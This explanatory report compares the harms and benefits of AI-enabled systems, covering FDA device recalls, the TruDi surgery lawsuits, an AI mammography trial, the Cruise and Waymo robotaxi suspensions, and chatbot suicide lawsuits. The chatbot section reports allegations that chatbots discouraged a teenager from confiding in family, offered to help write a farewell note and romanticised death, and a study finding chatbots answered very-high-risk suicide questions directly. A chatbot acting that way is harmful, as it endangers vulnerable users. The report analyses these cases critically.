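The FDA sorts recalls by the danger of the defect. A Class I defect has a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. In Class II, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is unlikely. A Class III defect is unlikely to harm anyone. The class does not determine the remedy. The FDA put the Prizm fault in Class I, but it advised automatic replacement only for devices that had already shown the fault and otherwise left the choice to patients and their doctors.

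FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) explains how officials choose between removing a flawed device and keeping it available. To assess benefit, they consider how much the device helps, how many patients it helps and for how long, and whether another treatment could replace it. To assess risk, they consider how severe and how likely the harm is, how many defective units are in circulation, and whether a user could spot the defect in time. They also consider uncertainty, the manufacturer's record and what patients would accept. Officials follow no formula and may weight these factors differently from case to case.

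The guidance illustrates this with simplified or hypothetical cases:

- **A coated implant** cuts the risk of blood clots by more than 80%, but three of the first 3,000 malfunction and cause extra bleeding without serious injury. Nothing comparable is available, and removing it would cancel hundreds of operations. The FDA calls this a Class II recall and lets the company warn users instead of withdrawing the implant.
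- **A pregnancy test** gives too many false positives. Shops sell plenty of accurate alternatives, so the manufacturer removes the affected batches.
- **A radiation machine** is 80% more effective than its rivals against certain aggressive cancers but more likely than expected to damage healthy tissue in an identifiable group of patients. It stays on the market with a warning about that group.

The FDA is using a form of the net-safety argument here, comparing the defective device with the best available alternative. The third case resembles Dengvaxia, but doctors can identify the patients at higher risk without waiting for a new test. In the examples where a defective device stays in use, the manufacturer also tells users about the problem or changes the instructions. Guidant wanted to keep its devices in use without doing either.

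### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

By early 2026 the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may contain no AI, and the manufacturer usually doesn't have to test the new one on patients.

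In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI-enabled medical devices against FDA recall records up to November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. These devices accounted for 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events.

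Of the 182 recall events of AI devices, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison shows how early the recalls came, not how likely a device was to be recalled. About 3.4% of the AI devices were recalled in their first year, and about 8% within five years.

Many of the recalled products had no reported clinical validation, meaning no reported test on patients or existing patient data. These products made up 40% of recalled devices from private companies, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said that the "vast majority"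 of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, according to MedTech Dive.

A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers. Public companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls, perhaps partly because their products are more widely used, which gives doctors more chances to notice a fault. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, since a recall may be a software correction made before anyone is hurt.

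The lack of validation matters more for the net-safety argument than the number of recalls. If nobody has compared a device's results with those of doctors working without it, nobody knows whether it reduces total harm. Two devices with the same recall record could differ greatly in how many patients they help.

### A stroke after sinus surgery

In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, operated on Erin Ralph's sinuses using TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had announced the addition of AI to TruDi the year before. Ralph's lawsuit alleges that the system misled the surgeon about the position of his instruments and that he injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. She had a stroke and, according to a fundraising appeal, surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain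 room to swell. More than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace.

According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received reports of seven TruDi malfunctions and one injury in the three years or so before the AI upgrade. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. Another patient, Donna Fernihough, alleges in her own lawsuit that she too had a carotid injury and a stroke.

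Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any of the injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The reports to the FDA are also unconfirmed, often lack detail and can include the same incident more than once. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many operations surgeons performed with each version, since wider use alone would produce more reports. The same surgeon operated on both women, so the two strokes are not independent tests of the software. It would be more useful to compare the rates of arterial injury per operation with the AI version, the earlier version and no navigation system.

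The FDA has also lost some of the staff who would examine such questions. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main imaging and software unit left after cuts in early 2025.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Unlike TruDi, AI-supported breast screening has been compared with screening without AI in a randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on this trial, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them look for cancer.

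| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish a reduction.

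The improvement in detection is statistically clearer, but its benefit to patients is harder to judge. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the AI group started with more cancer by chance, many of the extra tumours would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years.

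Finding those tumours early may save lives, but some might never have caused illness, and treating them would do harm. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. This is mildly reassuring because confined cancers are more often harmless. Data on breast cancer deaths would settle the question, but the trial's main outcome was interval cancers.

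Earlier results from the trial also showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That saving came from replacing many double readings with single ones, so clinics where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States, couldn't save work in the same way.

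### When the AI misses a cancer

About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the control group, which shows that ordinary screening misses at least as many. Without the control group, the 82 cases would look like a list of AI failures, much as the TruDi reports do. Because the women were randomly assigned, the comparison also avoids most of the disputes over benchmarks raised by Waymo's crash record.

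The trial's totals, like Waymo's, don't show how many people were harmed who otherwise wouldn't have been, because two radiologists might have caught some of the 82 cancers. Researchers could find out by using both methods to read the same mammograms and following up the women flagged by either one.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results are evidence for AI and radiologists working together, not for AI alone. A woman whose cancer is missed can ask a named doctor to explain the reading, and can sue if it was negligent. But a responsible doctor makes patients safer only if that doctor can catch the machine's mistakes. A radiologist looks at the same image as the software and can reach a different conclusion. A surgeon who relies on a navigation system to locate an instrument may have no independent way to check it in time. Oukrop's doctors could not guard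 against a fault they had never heard of.

Radiologists may also pay less attention to a mammogram that the software has rated low-risk, and when only one radiologist reads it, no colleague can catch what they miss. The trial's totals already include any such lapses during 2021 and 2022, but radiologists' habits may change after years of working with the software.

Missed cancers rarely cause an outcry like the one after Oukrop's death. A woman usually learns months later that her cancer was missed, and careful radiologists miss cancers too. The reaction would probably be harsher if almost any radiologist would have spotted the missed tumour and the software had sent the mammogram to only one reader, even if AI-supported screening missed fewer cancers overall.

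## The suspensions of Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Unlike missed cancers, robotaxi mistakes happen on public roads, often on camera. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has twice responded to such mistakes with a suspension, which stops some or all use until the company meets stated conditions. In October 2023 it took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads after one dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, where they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.

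### The Cruise crash, second by second

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's cameras and sensors. Cruise (2024) filed this analysis with a state regulator, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with officials. The times below start when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023 in downtown San Francisco.

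| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | A human driver in a Nissan, in the lane beside the robotaxi, hits her at about 22 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's path |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops for the first time, then moves off again |
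| +5.8 | Its software registers a fault and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet beyond its first stop |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit the woman too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and they need more than a second even for an expected one. The robotaxi began braking about half a second after she landed.

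The Cruise car could have reacted earlier. Its software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan but did not plan for a collision between them. By Exponent's figures, the car would have just avoided her if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and braked two seconds later would have done so about a tenth of a second before that point, so a quick driver might have stopped in time.

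The robotaxi's behaviour after the impact is much harder to defend. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. It drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

One camera showed her legs beside a rear wheel. The software briefly detected them but did not classify them as a person. The car finally stopped because the software registered a fault when that wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

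### What Cruise told regulators

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct these reports, and the company showed reporters a video that ended before its own car hit the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved forward with her underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day.

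Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and let the "video speak for itself". What they learned from it varied widely:

| Officials | What they saw or heard |
|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire departments | Watched the full video several times on 3 October, noticed the second movement and asked about it |
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Watched over a poor connection on 3 October and received a copy within hours |
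| California DMV | Watched over a poor connection on 3 October and received a copy on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | Heard about the crash by phone on 3 October and received a copy on 19 October, with a written account that left out the dragging |

Nobody from Cruise raised the dragging unprompted in the first round of meetings. The DMV maintains that it did not see the whole video on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and its owner General Motors, was not certain which version Cruise had played. It thought Cruise had probably played the full video, but that the picture may have frozen at the crucial moment. On 13 October Cruise offered the DMV a longer video without the camera angles that showed the movement most clearly, and officials had to insist on the original.

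The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff. It found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors, which was also the firm's client.

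The conclusion about intent has looked weaker since November 2024, when Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

### Which mattered more, the crash or the disclosure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 for two reasons. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's other cars might also respond dangerously after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The DMV argued that this omission made it harder to judge the cars' safety and so created an "unreasonable risk". A risk can be unacceptable under that standard regardless of a system's overall record.

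The car's behaviour justified some kind of halt. A car can hit a pedestrian on almost any street, so the DMV could not have removed the danger by closing one type of road to Cruise. But the fault looked fixable. In early November Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and told NHTSA it had developed an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. If the car's driving had been the only problem, tests of that update might have allowed Cruise to return within months.

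Cruise's incomplete disclosure made returning to service much harder, because a regulator has to rely on a company's data to judge whether a repair works. Before it would consider lifting the suspension, the DMV wanted Cruise to identify the cause of the crash, prove that it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start.

The penalties also suggest that Cruise's failures of disclosure mattered more than how its car drove. In January 2024, Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 that month and eventually paid $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and the Justice Department case ended with a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties were for what Cruise had reported or left out.

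The fines, about $2.1 million in total, were small compared with the loss of the business. Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only reason for the decision.

### Waymo's freeway failures

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

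Waymo restricted its freeway driving the next day. SFist (2026) reported that freeway rides stopped in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. One passenger had thought they were going to die, and Waymo offered three free rides, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human. By 29 June all of them had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the cars inside them. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and gradually brought back public rides from late July.

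Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

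The DMV imposed its freeway restriction on 11 November and made it public on 17 November. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its markets outside California, where the DMV has no authority.

Two days after the announcement, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second problem with an update. As of 30 November it had no fix for the first, so its cars were staying off freeways.

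### School buses, floods and a child near a school

Waymo had trouble correcting another failure before the freeway ones. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then moved off while its stop arm was still out, because the software calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and reports no collisions.

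Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still ordered that recall. It apparently did not accept that such a failure was tolerable as long as human drivers failed too. Its decision fits a behaviour floor, a rule that certain failures are unacceptable however good the average record is.

Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. It found that most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents. The period after it was about six times as long as the period before, so even if the update had cut weekly incidents by 80%, slightly more than half of all incidents could still have come afterwards.

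Flooding led to another recall, of 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a temporary remedy, introduced the same day, that kept cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding. The remedy did not remove the problem, and in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

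In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That comparison starts from the moment the child appeared. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. The crash looks like a success for Waymo compared with a driver with good reflexes going the same speed, but possibly a failure compared with one who would have slowed down beforehand.

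### Waymo's case and the regulator's

Waymo defends its freeway driving by citing its overall safety record and the absence of collisions or injuries in the November incidents. A spokesperson called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description is hard to justify because there were eleven incidents in 40 days, or about one every four days.

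The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. If 11 cars enter closed lanes and none crashes, the chance of a crash per entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is even weaker because some of those cars entered the same closure on the same day.

The overall record is much larger, but Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets. Driving on city streets tests how a system handles traffic lights, parked cars and people crossing, mostly at low speed. It provides little evidence of how a car will handle temporary cones at freeway speeds, or whether it will leave a closed lane after entering one.

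Even a record that included freeways could hide the problem, because construction zones make up so little driving. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs through such a zone, and a system crashes 20 times as often as human drivers there but 82% less often everywhere else. If human drivers crash equally often per mile in both places, the system's overall crash rate would still be 80% lower than theirs.

The people at risk in that example would mostly be road workers on foot. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but its comparison leaves out workers behind cones on a freeway. If Waymo's cars endanger these workers more than human drivers do, deploying the cars transfers risk to them from other road users.

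The regulator's strongest point is that the failure recurred after Waymo said it had fixed it. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. In July Waymo reported that every driverless car had the fix, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. The autumn incidents may have had different technical causes from those in the spring, but if so, Waymo's tests still had not shown how its cars would handle unfamiliar closures.

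The DMV's case also has a gap, because a count of Waymo's incidents does not by itself show that its cars are worse than human drivers, who enter closed lanes and hit road workers too. Showing that would require comparing how often each enters closed lanes per freeway mile. Waymo's rate might have fallen if its freeway driving grew several times over between spring and autumn. The DMV did not need a comparison with human drivers to conclude that the fix had failed, but it would need one to show that the restriction reduces total harm.

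### What a suspension costs

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, phoned the head of the DMV on the morning of the 2023 order. By his own account, he asked whether suspending a permit over an accident that a human had started was right for the industry. InsideEVs reported that Cruise publicly said it developed and deployed its cars "in an effort to save lives". This reasoning draws on RAND's argument that delaying deployment leads to more deaths.

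Nobody could show that suspending Cruise in 2023 increased total harm. The company had driven just over five million miles, and the crash that led to the suspension was its first to injure a pedestrian. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about one crash with a serious injury or death in that distance. Cruise had at least one, so nobody could tell from its record whether its cars were more or less likely than human drivers to have such a crash.

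The indirect effects are harder to estimate. The industry lost Cruise, a large developer that might later have produced safer cars. But the suspension also gave other companies a strong reason to report crashes fully, which lets regulators trust their safety records more.

A complete ban on Waymo would do far more harm. If human drivers had driven the four million miles a week that its cars were covering in March 2026, Waymo's published rates imply that there would have been about 12 more injury crashes a week. If half those miles were empty trips that nobody would have needed to drive, the figure would be about 5. The same calculation gives two to four extra crashes with a serious injury or death every five weeks.

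California's order avoids most of that loss. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, the only roads where its published comparison shows a benefit. It had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo can also keep learning from freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

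The restriction may still cause harm. A passenger who wants a quick trip across Los Angeles may now drive instead of taking a robotaxi, and human drivers may be more dangerous on freeways too. Waymo would have a strong argument against the order if it could show that its freeway driving, including the times its cars entered construction zones, causes less harm per mile than human driving.

### Whether the bar should rise as fleets grow

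Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but that companies should meet a much higher standard as they expand. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he said. He also thinks people are wrong to expect the technology to be perfect, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about its limits and the remote staff who help the cars.

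Someone who counts only total harm has no reason to raise the bar in this way. If each robotaxi mile is safer than a human-driven mile, driving ten times as many miles prevents ten times as much harm. Taken literally, Reimer's standard could block an expansion that saves lives, because an 82% reduction makes injury crashes about five or six times rarer, less than one order of magnitude.

His view is more persuasive when applied to shared faults. A human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't cause other drivers to misread it, but every car in a fleet may run the same software. Five Waymos drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. The school bus problem appeared when one software release reached the whole fleet. As a fleet grows, one bad update can endanger more people before anyone notices, and the fleet's past record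 is of little use in predicting such a failure.

This is a reason to control updates more strictly and detect faults faster, which a company can do without first making its cars many times safer on average. A larger fleet would also produce more conspicuous failures, even if its cars drove no worse. With ten times the freeway driving and the same error rate, Waymo would have had 110 incidents in those 40 days instead of 11, or nearly three a day. The public might not accept that, whatever the overall benefit.

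### Conditions for return

The California DMV wants Waymo to prove that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the state's freeways. Potter reports no timeline for the decision. In 2023, Cruise also had to explain why it had withheld information, a requirement Waymo does not face.

The DMV has not publicly said how reliable the cars must be, but it could set a threshold that Waymo could realistically test. If the cars encountered 3,000 closures without wrongly entering any, the DMV could be 95% confident that they fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000. Waymo could collect those encounters with specialists at the wheel and add simulations of rare, dangerous situations.

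The closures would have to be varied and new to the software. Waymo's summer update was supposed to handle the situations its cars had met in Phoenix and the Bay Area, and passing a test of those same situations would not have predicted what happened in October.

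## Chatbots, suicides and the missing count of benefits

Waymo's critics and defenders can argue over the same record of crashes and miles, but chatbots have no equivalent record, and nobody knows how many suicides they have contributed to or prevented. Dozens of families allege that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death, while defenders of the technology point to the many people who have nobody else to tell about their distress.

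### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, aged 14. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, friends and romantic partners. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and had urged him to "come home" shortly before he died.

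The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death.

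The case ended without a trial after Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

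### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, of Orange County, California, died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family, gave him harmful information and offered to help write a farewell note. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also claim OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

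OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In November 2025, it responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both sides can cite those 100 referrals. They may have been real attempts to get him help, but a careful adult who had seen the danger 100 times would have told someone. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether the chatbot caused his death, either. A teenager who is already at risk still counts as an additional victim if he would have lived without the chatbot.

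In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raines' lawsuit and 12 others against OpenAI proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 in December. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI designed it to create emotional intimacy at the expense of safety. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law.

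Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, filed one of the newest lawsuits. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. He also alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son wrote about suicidal thoughts.

Not everyone whose death led to a lawsuit was a user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed himself and his mother, Suzanne Adams. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

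Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. The cases against OpenAI were still pending in early December, and the accounts of what ChatGPT did to these users remain allegations.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

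The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on established methods of psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) recruited 210 American adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The trial gave 106 of them unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 no access. For four more weeks, the first group could still use Therabot but received no prompts from it.

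Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Among users at risk of an eating disorder, concern about weight and body image had fallen by 19%.

These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, and many people improve without treatment. Average depression scores fell by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points in the control group. Access to Therabot accounts for a little under half of the Therabot group's improvement, which is still a substantial effect.

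The researchers checked Therabot's conversations with participants and were ready to step in if someone was in danger or Therabot replied badly, which they say happened rarely. If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line. Michael Heinz, who led the study, warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

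A smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On the main depression scale, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without a chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations with the therapy app and 0.44 with ChatGPT. A second depression scale and the measures of anxiety and well-being showed no significant benefit. The therapy app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

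This is some evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help people with mild problems. But Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, and the ChatGPT group had only 60 people. The trial reported no safety incidents, which in a group that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

Pooling more trials gives a similar result. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a review from November 2026, combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, so the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about two-thirds of the control group. In eight studies of anxiety, it finds almost no effect.

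### Users in crisis and the replies they get

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies these rates to about 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

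OpenAI cautions that catching enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. When a problem is this rare, even a few errors matter. Suppose 0.05% of users are really planning suicide and the system finds all of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag about 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of them would be false alarms.

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o counted 52% fewer undesirable answers. Any two clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time.

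An independent test was less reassuring. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions about suicide. The researchers asked each question 100 times through the consumer version and 100 times through the API, which other companies use to build a model into their own products. Clinicians had previously rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly.

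| Share of questions answered directly | Consumer version | API |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| High-risk questions | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very-high-risk questions | 4.6% | 24.8% |

The first row is not a failure rate, because some of the questions were harmless requests for statistics or pleas for advice, and a reply that urged the user to call a crisis line could count as a direct answer. The last row is more worrying, because a developer who adds no safeguards could expose users to about five times as many direct answers to the most dangerous questions as the consumer versions give.

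Cantor and colleagues asked each question in a fresh session, whereas the lawsuits mostly concern conversations that lasted weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It later reported over 95% reliability on its own set of long, difficult conversations.

### Why these figures do not add up to a net-safety claim

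OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million is an estimate of how many people write something alarming in a week. It doesn't count the harms that chatbots cause or prevent, and many of these people were probably in distress before they opened the app. It doesn't give a yearly total either, which could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people write every week, to 62 million, if they are different each week.

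Multiplying the 1.2 million people a week by a failure rate doesn't show how many were harmed or helped. GPT-5 broke OpenAI's rules in 9% of the test conversations, which would give 108,000 people a week. But OpenAI had picked those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the ordinary failure rate should be lower. A reply may also break the rules without doing harm, or follow them without doing any good.

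The lawsuits can't provide the missing count either. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of suicides worldwide at 720,000 to 800,000 a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, there would be 70,000 to 80,000 such deaths among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising the rate by 1% would add 700 to 800 deaths a year, and lowering it by 1% would prevent about as many. Thirty-three lawsuits are compatible with either effect. A family can find a chat history after a death and sue, but no one can count the users who put the phone down and call a friend.

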